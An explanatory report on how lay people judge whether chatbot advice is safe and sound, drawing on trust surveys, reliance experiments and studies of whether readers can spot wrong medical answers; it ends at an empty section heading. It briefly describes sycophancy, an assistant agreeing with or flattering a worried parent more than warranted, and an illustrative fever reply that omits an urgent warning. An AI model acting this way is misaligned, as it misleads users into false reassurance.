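# How lay users judge whether AI advice is safe and of good quality

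## What does it take to judge AI advice?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now answer questions that people used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. Most people who ask are *lay users*, meaning they have no professional training in the field they are asking about. They have to decide whether the answer is sound and whether to act on it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people make that decision and how often they get it right.

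*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use conversational AI at more than a billion a month. (An LLM, or large language model, is the system that generates a chatbot's text.) Not all of them want advice, but many ask about health. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy organisation KFF, 32% of American adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, about the same share as had used social media for it. Most wanted a quick answer, and some had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

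### A baby with a fever

Suppose a parent finds one evening that their ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and asks a chatbot what to do. Parents are likely to ask about fever, since it is one of their main sources of anxiety, according to *The Relationship Between Parents' E-Health Literacy and Their Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices*. The chatbot replies that fevers are very common in young children and usually pass within four days. It recommends plenty of milk, regular checks during the night, and a call to the doctor if the fever lasts five days.

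All of this agrees with the general advice in *High temperature (fever) in children*, a guide for parents from the NHS, Britain's public health service. The reply would be good advice for a healthy three-year-old. But it leaves out the guide's instruction to call 111, the telephone line for urgent medical advice, if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38C or more.

*Advice quality* means how correct, complete and suited to the person's situation the advice is. Each sentence of the reply is correct, but the reply is incomplete and doesn't suit the person's situation. It is also *unsafe advice*, meaning advice likely to cause harm if followed. False reassurance and missing warnings count as much as dangerous instructions. Poor advice is often unsafe, but not always. If a chatbot's advice were to take a cheerful four-year-old with a mild temperature to hospital, the advice would be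 bad and the family would lose an evening, but the child would probably come to no harm.

We also need to distinguish the parent's trust from their reliance. *Trust* is a person's stated belief that an adviser is reliable. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, such as adopting it, changing an earlier answer or acting on it. The parent might tell a pollster that nobody should trust a chatbot with medicine, yet still follow its advice to stay at home that night because nobody else was awake to ask.

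People can also trust an adviser more without acting differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of £97 to give to charity after talking to an AI adviser, after talking to a human adviser, or without any advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their final donations did not differ between the three conditions. When asked directly, the model gave the full £97 in all 20 tries, so it had a clear leaning, although it may not have pressed it in conversation. Most people already have views about charity, and a parent who has no idea what a temperature of 38.5C means in a young baby may be easier to sway. Still, the result is a reason not to infer behaviour from a trust rating.

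A parent who stays at home because of the fever reply may be *overrelying*, which means following advice that is wrong or that the person had good reason to doubt. A parent who was suspicious of all AI advice might avoid this mistake, but would also ignore a correct instruction to call 111. The goal is *calibration*, a match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how often that adviser is right.

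Both ideas assume that someone can establish the right answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that most research on reliance therefore uses questions with a checkable answer. They argue that sensible use is harder to tell from overreliance when the question is whether to quit a job or leave a partner. The answer to such questions depends partly on the asker's own values, so findings about reliance on medical facts or forecasts may not carry over to relationship advice.

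### Why advice is hard to check

The gap in knowledge that led the parent to ask also makes it harder for them to check the reply. To notice the missing warning, they would need to know that age changes the rule.

In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, a study at a children's hospital in Shanghai, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about childhood fever to four chatbots from 2023. They showed the answers to senior paediatricians and to relatives of young patients. The doctors rated the two versions of ChatGPT clearly above YouChat and Perplexity. The relatives' scores showed no significant difference between the four, and many relatives gave every answer ten out of ten. When the researchers later asked why, the relatives said they lacked the medical knowledge to tell whether an answer was correct. They also found the answers too technical, and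 so long that the main point was hard to find.

The comparison is rough because the relatives saw shorter answers than the doctors did and were asked about clarity and comfort, while the doctors were asked about correctness. The researchers had also removed the 11 answers, out of 120, that they considered misleading or risky before any relative saw them. One was a reply from the older ChatGPT about alternating paracetamol and ibuprofen, which the NHS tells parents not to do unless a health professional advises it. So the study doesn't show whether relatives would have caught the worst answers. These limits do less to weaken the relatives' own account of why they could not judge.

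People who cannot assess the substance of an answer have to rely on *cues*. A cue is any feature of an answer or its source that a person uses as a sign of quality, such as length, a confident tone or a familiar brand. A cue helps only to the extent that it correlates with correctness.

People rarely get *ground-truth feedback* in ordinary life, meaning that they rarely learn afterwards whether the advice was correct. A child's temperature usually returns to normal within one to four days, so most parents who follow the bad reply will see the baby recover and may well conclude that the chatbot was right. Faults in advice about a pension or a will can take decades to appear, if they ever do. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but a person can find an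 answer helpful without ever learning whether it was true.

Bad outcomes are no easier to interpret. If the baby gets worse, the cause may be the delay, or an infection that would have taken the same course without the delay. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

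### Credence goods

Economists call a product with this problem a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer cannot verify its quality even after use. Common examples are car repairs, medical treatment and legal advice. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, and experience goods, which they can judge only after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

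In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the economists Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define the term a little differently. Its essential feature for them is that the expert knows better than the customers what they need. Afterwards a customer can see only whether the problem is still there. If the car runs, the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or just an adjustment. They call doing too little *undertreatment* and doing too much *overtreatment*. The fever reply is undertreatment, while sending the healthy four-year-old to hospital is overtreatment, which is harder to detect because the child gets better and the trip looks prudent.

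A customer's knowledge matters in these markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This difference is what one would expect if surgeons found it easier to sell an operation to people who could not question it, though it does not prove that the extra operations were needless.

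Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, argues that the idea fits chatbots because people who use an LLM as their main source of expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. He tested this with a market game. Each customer had either a large or a small problem, without knowing which, and could either pay an expert to treat it or leave with a small guaranteed sum. When no rule required the expert to solve the problem, people were less willing to approach an LLM than a human expert.

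Still, the economic theory fits AI advice imperfectly. Most of it concerns cheating by experts who know the right treatment and profit from selling another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside the possibility that experts differ in their ability to diagnose. That possibility is the main worry with a chatbot, which has no treatment to sell but may be wrong. The usual protections also work poorly for AI advice. A customer can ask a mechanic to hand over the replaced part, and a warranty makes the garage pay for a failed repair. A parent who gets advice from a chatbot has no part to inspect and seldom has a warranty.

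### How researchers measure reliance

Since stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, researchers need to observe reliance directly. The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. Any change between the two answers shows the effect of the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies this method to AI. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, made a final prediction, and rated their confidence again.

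When the answers are numbers, researchers can express the change as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. For example, a parent might be asked after how many days of fever the NHS recommends calling 111. The parent first guesses 10, sees a chatbot's answer of 5, and settles on 8. The weight is (8 − 10) / (5 − 10) = 0.4, so the parent moved 40% of the way towards the advice.

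The right answer is 5, so the parent should have moved all the way to the chatbot's answer. Now suppose the chatbot answers 15 and the parent's final answer is 12. The weight is again 0.4, since (12 − 10) / (15 − 10) = 0.4, but this time the parent has moved away from the right answer. The weight of advice measures only reliance, so judging calibration also requires knowing how good the advice was.

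How much weight a person should give advice depends on the typical size of their own errors and the adviser's. If the judge and the adviser make independent errors that don't lean high or low, the most accurate blend of their answers gives the advice a weight of *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of the judge's errors and *a* is that of the adviser's. When the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, a plain average. When the judge's errors are three times as large as the adviser's, it is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A lay user of a chatbot can't calculate this weight because they know neither *s* nor *a*.

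*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that respondents gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. This may not hold for AI advice. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw two AI recommendations gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight, about the same as if they had averaged all three numbers.

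The method is somewhat artificial because it makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, and the parent with the thermometer may have had no answer to begin with. Having to give one may make people stick to it, so laboratory studies may understate how far people follow a chatbot at home. The parent is also deciding whether to call, which a percentage can't describe.

### How good the adviser is

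How much anyone should rely on an AI assistant depends on how often it is right, and by late 2026 the leading ones are very good. AI models have helped prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a computer has checked the proof line by line. Yet models of the same generation still get some questions wrong that most adults can answer in about a minute.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 86% under a stricter standard that measured consistency, where a model passed a group only if it got all four variants right on each of four tries, 16 correct answers in all.

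These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, allowed no web search, and included many picture puzzles. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes. They got 91% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three in four people could solve.

People and the models struggled with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. A parent's sense of what is difficult is therefore a poor guide to when a chatbot will fail. It may correctly explain how a fever medicine works but misread the label in a photo of the bottle.

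Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered the familiar version of a question, or accepted a false premise, and missed a detail that changed the answer. The fever reply has the same fault, since it gives the standard answer for a typical child, but the parallel is only suggestive because riddles differ from medical questions.

Kelly and colleagues tested each model at a single point in time, but the assistant on a parent's phone can change. *Drift* is a change in an assistant's behaviour over time, between versions or within one long conversation. A *silent update* changes a deployed AI system's behaviour without public disclosure, so an assistant that earned some confidence in spring may behave differently by autumn. The answer can also depend on who is asking and how. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user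 more than is warranted, so it may agree too readily with a parent who types "it's probably just a cold, isn't it?"

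## What do people say they trust and fear?

In a British survey from December 2025, 67% of those asked about health said they at least somewhat trusted AI chatbots on the subject. In the same survey, 70% said they worried about the risks of chatbots. These answers are easier to reconcile once we know which subjects people trust chatbots on and what they fear.

### Trust by subject

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 people how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources, including chatbots, search engines and experts. People answered on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each person answered for two of six subjects, so each row below is based on answers from roughly 650 people.

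| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

People trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every subject. They also trusted friends and family more, except on climate change. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots.

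Relationships may score low partly because "accuracy" is an odd word for advice about a marriage. Despite the low trust, 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through a relationship problem.

Regular use predicted trust better than age, gender, education or politics. The odds ratios for weekly users ranged from 3.27 on elections to 4.54 on law. These ratios compare odds, not percentages. On health the ratio was 3.64, so if 50% of less frequent users trusted chatbots, about 78% of weekly users would. Use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

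The link between trust and use also suggests that the headline figures are too high for Britain as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and about 68% of their sample used a chatbot every week. They cite a 2026 survey by the BBC and the pollster Ipsos that put weekly use at 35%. If trust within each group stayed the same but only 35% were weekly users, the figure for health would fall from 67% to roughly 57%.

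### American answers on health

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Among people who ever got health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who got health information from doctors and other health care providers called it highly accurate. The figure was 48% for major health websites and 7% for social media.

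British and American answers are closer than the reports' summaries suggest. In Britain, 18% trusted chatbots "very much" on health and another 49% "somewhat". Enock and Margetts call this relatively high trust, while Pasquini and colleagues describe their American respondents as split. Much of the difference comes from the scale, since "somewhat" was the second-highest of four answers in Britain and the middle of five in America. The American survey also asked the question only of people who used chatbots for health.

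Frequent users were again the most positive. Of those who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it sometimes or rarely.

People rate chatbots higher when asked about helpfulness. In a later Pew survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 47% of Americans who used chatbots for health considered the information extremely or very helpful. The surveys were eight months apart and defined users differently, so the gap between 47% and the earlier survey's 18% is only approximate. People can also find an answer helpful because it is quick or free, even if it is inaccurate.

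People express the least trust when pollsters ask about AI without naming a subject. YouGov (2026) found in a February poll that 58% of Americans trusted "AI" not much or not at all.

### What people worry about

Two large studies let people describe their worries about AI in their own words. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users around the world. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could count in several. The Anthropic study probably understates how worried people in general are, because its participants already found AI useful, were talking to the company's own product, and were asked about their hopes first.

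The most common worry among the Claude users was unreliability, named by about 27%. This included invented facts, fake citations and checking that took so much effort that it defeated the purpose. In a separate count, 37% of interviewees said at some point that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions with AI's help, so the mistakes had not led them to give up on it.

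Pew's closest category to distrust of AI advice, at 18%, is the fear that AI will make it harder for people to tell what is real, through fakes and misinformation. A person can have that fear and still trust a chatbot's advice about a rash.

Neither study counted fear of manipulation separately, but some people expressed it. One Dutch office worker feared that AI built for advertising and spying would make everything around them "smart in a way that slightly works against me". Another 11% of the Claude users worried about sycophancy, which can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. An American said Claude had reinforced a false picture of the problems in their family. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of users' online posts, describes people who felt manipulated when an update changed a chatbot they were attached to.

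Among people who told Pew they saw high risks, the most common main reason, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically. A similar worry emerged in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), for which 1,000 Americans ranked 136 statements about making AI safe. The top-ranked statement, written by a participant, warned against overreliance on something people don't understand. At a follow-up meeting, one participant compared ChatGPT with satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap."

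Better advice would not remove this fear, and might make it worse. Another participant at the meeting expected AI to eventually make better decisions than people, and feared the loss of control that would follow. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which gathered testimonials from chatbot users aged 18 to 25, likewise concludes that constantly handing tasks to a chatbot can reduce young adults' autonomy.

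The share of people who have this fear depends heavily on how the question is asked. Pew's 27% of 57% comes to about 15% of all adults. But when a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026) showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, 56% said they were at least somewhat worried about becoming dependent on AI for thinking. People shown a list can pick as many harms as they like, including ones they would not have brought up themselves. The worry was also mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of the worried said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who were not worried.

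Finally, many people are uneasy about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% a positive one. These answers reveal little about how people view chatbot advice. When asked what technology first came to mind at the word "AI", about three in ten people mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. In Anthropic's interviews, concern about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern, so people who say they distrust AI may be thinking of job losses.

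### The fear that advice will turn dangerous

People may also fear that an assistant which gives sound advice today will later give dangerous instructions. They could have four different causes in mind. Suppose a chatbot used to tell parents to call 111 when a ten-week-old baby had a fever, and one night it tells a parent to wait. The company may have changed the model. Over a long conversation, the chatbot may have started agreeing with the parent, who hopes it's only a cold. Someone may have tampered with the system. Or the AI may have acquired aims of its own that the advice serves.

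None of the surveys and interview studies described so far asked people directly whether they fear any of these four things happening to the advice they get, so we don't know how common these fears are. There is some evidence about related worries.

Changes that companies make to their chatbots have drawn the most comment, mainly from people who are attached to a chatbot. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) combines interviews and a survey of people with AI companions. Participants felt the company's influence through unexplained updates and new safety restrictions, which they saw as imposed on their companion from outside. A third of the Reddit discussions in the study dealt with model changes or ways to reduce their effects.

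Such users, however, complain mostly about lost quality or too much caution. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a chatbot app, found recurring complaints about content filters, advertisements and worse memory. A user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) objected that new safety updates were blocking conversations "I've had safely for months". Among Anthropic's interviewees, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too agreeable. Complaints don't prove that anything changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that an unchanged model will disappoint people whose expectations have risen.

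The survey questions most relevant to long conversations are about mental health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* (2026) reports growing concern. Neither finding shows whether people expect the advice itself to get worse as a conversation goes on, but one researcher in Anthropic's interviews described something similar, a run of confident answers that were "wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

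Worries about criminals are common, but few are about criminals tampering with a person's own assistant. Among Pew's respondents who saw high risks, 11% mentioned crime and other bad uses, such as faking someone's voice. Anthropic's malicious use category, at 13%, ranges from scams to weapons. In most of these cases, the criminal uses AI against someone who may not have asked a chatbot for anything.

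Fear that AI will acquire its own aims is easier to find, though it usually concerns harm on a much larger scale than bad advice to one person. About 7% of the Claude users raised existential risk, a category that includes AI becoming uncontrollable or threatening human survival. In Anthropic's American survey, people worried more about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", although at least a quarter had some concern about each harm on the list. Pew's figure of 17% for worries about control is harder to interpret, because the man quoted under that heading feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about people rather than about AI's own aims.

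In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 86% of Americans said that public AI tools should not be allowed to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it, and 76% said the same about instructions for making weapons. These answers show where people want limits, but not whether they expect their own assistant to cross them.

### Holding both views at once

Many people are both enthusiastic and worried about chatbots. Enock and Margetts found that 77.3% of respondents were enthusiastic about the benefits and 69.6% were worried about the risks. These shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% of respondents must have said both.

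People's answers about trust concern the accuracy of information today, while many of their worries concern jobs, children or the next 20 years. People also worry more for others than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 31% of Americans expected AI to harm them personally, while 40% expected it to harm society.

But people who value a use of AI sometimes also fear its effects. Anthropic found that interviewees who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

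People who worry about AI are less likely to use chatbots for health, but some still do. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 21% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach immediately over a better one that is hard to reach.

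People who say they dislike AI advice may still be swayed by it. A trust rating also can't show whether someone's trust is well calibrated. One person who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" might half-believe everything it tells them, while another might accept its good answers and reject its bad ones. Both would give the same rating, but only the second is protected when an answer leaves out a warning.

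Pasquini and colleagues found that 50% of Americans reported at least some difficulty judging whether health information was accurate, while 49% reported little or none. These self-reports don't establish how well people judge information, because some of the confident half may be good judges and others may never have found out about their mistakes.

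## Can people tell good AI advice from bad by reading it?

Researchers can test people's judgement by showing lay users answers of known quality and asking which ones they believe. Two such studies seem to contradict each other. In one, people rated poor AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In the other, an answer's accuracy predicted people's trust in it better than anything else the researchers measured.

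When ChatGPT was new, researchers also tested whether people could tell a chatbot's replies from a clinician's. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) offered 392 Americans a bonus for correctly identifying whether ChatGPT or a clinician had written replies to patients. Participants were right about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This ability matters less now, because people who consult a chatbot know what they are reading, and knowing who wrote an answer doesn't tell them whether it is right.

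### Two studies, two results

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their ratings, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

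In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece. The answers were a random mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers, and participants did not know who had written each one. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors'. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

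For *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 15 short chatbot answers to 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The answers were about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Ten were right and five were wrong. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice, and whether they would seek a second opinion.

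People rated wrong advice about two points lower on trust than right advice. Age, gender, past use of chatbots for medical advice and confidence in understanding health information made no significant difference. Still, some people believed each wrong answer, from 11% for the one about heartburn to 36% for the one about the headache. The share who judged a right answer accurate ranged from 62%, for the one about the feverish child, to 87%.

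### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Denecke and Gabarron compared right chatbot answers with wrong ones. For their main finding, Shekar and colleagues compared poor AI answers with doctors' answers, which were not a gold standard. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and six other physicians who graded the answers without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's.

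People judged high-accuracy AI answers more favourably than low-accuracy ones, but the gap was only 8 percentage points (95% versus 87%). In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the gap between right and wrong answers was 53 points.

One likely reason is that the errors differed in kind. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some were blatant. The wrong heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous". GPT-3 made its mistakes while answering normally, so its wrong answers looked much like its good ones. One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed, a claim so mild that a reader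 with no medical training has little reason to object to it.

The studies also differed in who judged accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician checking them. Errors that can be spotted without a clinician's help are probably easier for lay readers to spot too. Shekar and colleagues used physicians, but their low-accuracy group was broad, since it included answers that received one "yes" and three "maybes". Those physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In the same study, physicians who knew the source graded AI answers below doctors' answers, while those who did not know graded the two about equally. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label, which would make people's trust in them less alarming.

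Denecke and Gabarron also showed everyone the answers in the same order, whereas Shekar and colleagues shuffled theirs. Each problem had three answers and, going by the numbering, the wrong one was always second. Participants had just read a right answer to the same problem, so they could compare the two, and they may have noticed the pattern. The wrong answer convinced 27%, 22% and 36% of people in the first three problems, and 11% and 17% in the last two. People may have learned to spot the errors, or the last two errors may have been easier to spot.

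*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the choice of errors matters. The researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. When people saw the AI's answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed with it 78% of the time if it was wrong and 67% of the time if it was right. The paper attributes this difference to the choice of questions. But an AI's error will also be convincing in ordinary life when it matches what most people already believe.

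Both medical studies have other limits. Participants imagined being the patient, or the parent of one, and reported what they would do. Someone with real chest pain knows more about their own symptoms, and may either read more carefully or cling to reassurance. Participants also didn't have to question the chatbot themselves, a step that *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* identifies as a further source of failure. GPT-3's answers were only about 40 words long, and newer models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may well be harder to see.

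### How much protection reading gives

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell two things apart, makes these results easier to compare. It uses both the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept, because a person who believes everything will accept all of them. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, an average of 75.2% of people judged a right answer accurate, and 22.6% judged a wrong answer accurate.

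The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. The impressions from right answers form a bell curve, and those from wrong answers form another bell curve of the same width, with a lower average. The reader calls an answer accurate if the impression is above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

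d′ = z(0.752) − z(0.226) = 0.68 − (−0.75) = 1.43

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The threshold is 0.68 standard deviations below the average right answer and 0.75 above the average wrong one, so d′, the distance between the two averages, is 1.43. A d′ of 0 would mean people could not tell right answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 1.43, someone shown one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 84% of the time.

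A person at home, however, mostly sees right answers. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's advice is wrong. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, 5.4% of chatbot answers about weight-loss surgery were incorrect, although rates vary a great deal between models and subjects. Out of 10,000 answers, 9,500 would be right and 500 wrong. Readers would accept 75.2% of the right ones (7,144) and 22.6% of the wrong ones (113).

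| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader accepts | 7,144 | 113 | 1.6% |
| Reader withholds assent | 2,356 | 387 | 14.1% |

Reading critically cuts the share of wrong advice from 5% to 1.6% among the answers people accept. But about 86% of the answers they doubt are right, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and even a modest rate of false alarms adds up. People who ignored everything they doubted would lose about six good answers for each bad one they avoided, which is a serious loss if one of the good answers was to call 111.

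The example depends on several simplifications. It counts a neutral rating as withholding assent. If we count only people who disagreed that the advice was accurate, about 18% of the advice they reject is wrong. The averages also combine 115 people who may have had different thresholds, and they are based on only five wrong answers. d′ would be 1.05 if every error were as convincing as the one about the headache, and 1.89 if every error were as easy to spot as the one about heartburn.

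The example also assumes that errors in daily life are as visible as those in the study. Repeating the calculation for the other two studies shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Share of accepted advice that is wrong, if 5% of all advice is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 75.2% | 22.6% | 1.43 | 1.6% |
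| Shekar and colleagues | 95% | 87% | 0.52 | 4.6% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 5.8% |

The studies measured acceptance in different ways, so the comparison is rough. But judging advice by reading it seems to give people hardly any protection against errors like GPT-3's, and on questions that most people get wrong, it leaves them slightly worse off than if they had accepted everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to the mix of errors that people encounter at home.

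### Tone and disclaimers

Denecke and Gabarron found that tentative wording, which might be expected to warn people, made almost no difference to how confident people thought a chatbot sounded. They tested eight answers in confident wording and seven in tentative wording. On a seven-point scale, right answers averaged 5.4 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording, while wrong answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1. People rated right answers as sounding more confident than wrong ones, perhaps because they took "sounds confident" to mean "sounds convincing".

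Participants were more willing to follow the two tentative wrong answers (averaging 3.7) than the three confident ones (2.6). Tentative wording may have made the wrong advice more acceptable, since "probably" can make false reassurance sound like a sensible guess. But the topics may also explain the difference, because the tentative answers were about chest pain and headache, while the confident ones were about a rash, heartburn and fever. According to an AI-generated summary of participants' comments, which no person checked, words like "probably" and "maybe" lowered people's confidence in the advice.

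Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. Seven of the answers included one, such as a reminder that the advice does not replace a professional opinion. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% for answers without one. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the share was lowest for a right answer about a rash and highest for the wrong answer about heartburn, so people seem to have reacted more to the advice than to the disclaimer.

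The study can't isolate the effect of disclaimers because their wording varied, and because six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were right while half of those without one were wrong. Denecke and Gabarron suggest tying the warning to the symptom and telling the person what to do. For example, someone with chest pain would be told that it could be a heart attack and that they should call an ambulance.

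### Errors that readers miss

The wrong answer that convinced the most people in Denecke and Gabarron's study was falsely reassuring. It gave eye strain or dehydration as the probable cause of a headache with disturbed vision, and recommended rest and water. Eye strain and dehydration are common causes of headaches. To reject the answer, a reader has to know that disturbed vision can be a sign of something more serious.

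In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the wrong answer about chest pain convinced 27% of people, more than the wrong answers about heartburn and a rash. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for chest pain or a child's fever, which people know to be dangerous, than for a rash or heartburn. How extreme the advice sounds may matter more than how dangerous the symptom is.

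Omissions are probably harder to notice, because there is no false sentence to object to. They are also common. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI left out something the patient needed.

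These were difficult cases, so the rates don't apply to a parent's question about fever. But if 24.6% of advice were wrong and people spotted errors as well as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did, about 9% of the advice they accepted would still be wrong. The share is probably higher when most of the errors are omissions.

People can also miss that advice doesn't suit them. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an AI adviser that used people's investment preferences with one that did not. People made better decisions with the personalised adviser, but they could not tell which kind they had, and they trusted both equally. When the personalised adviser had poor information about someone's preferences, it steered them towards the wrong investments.

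### Lay and expert ratings of the same answers

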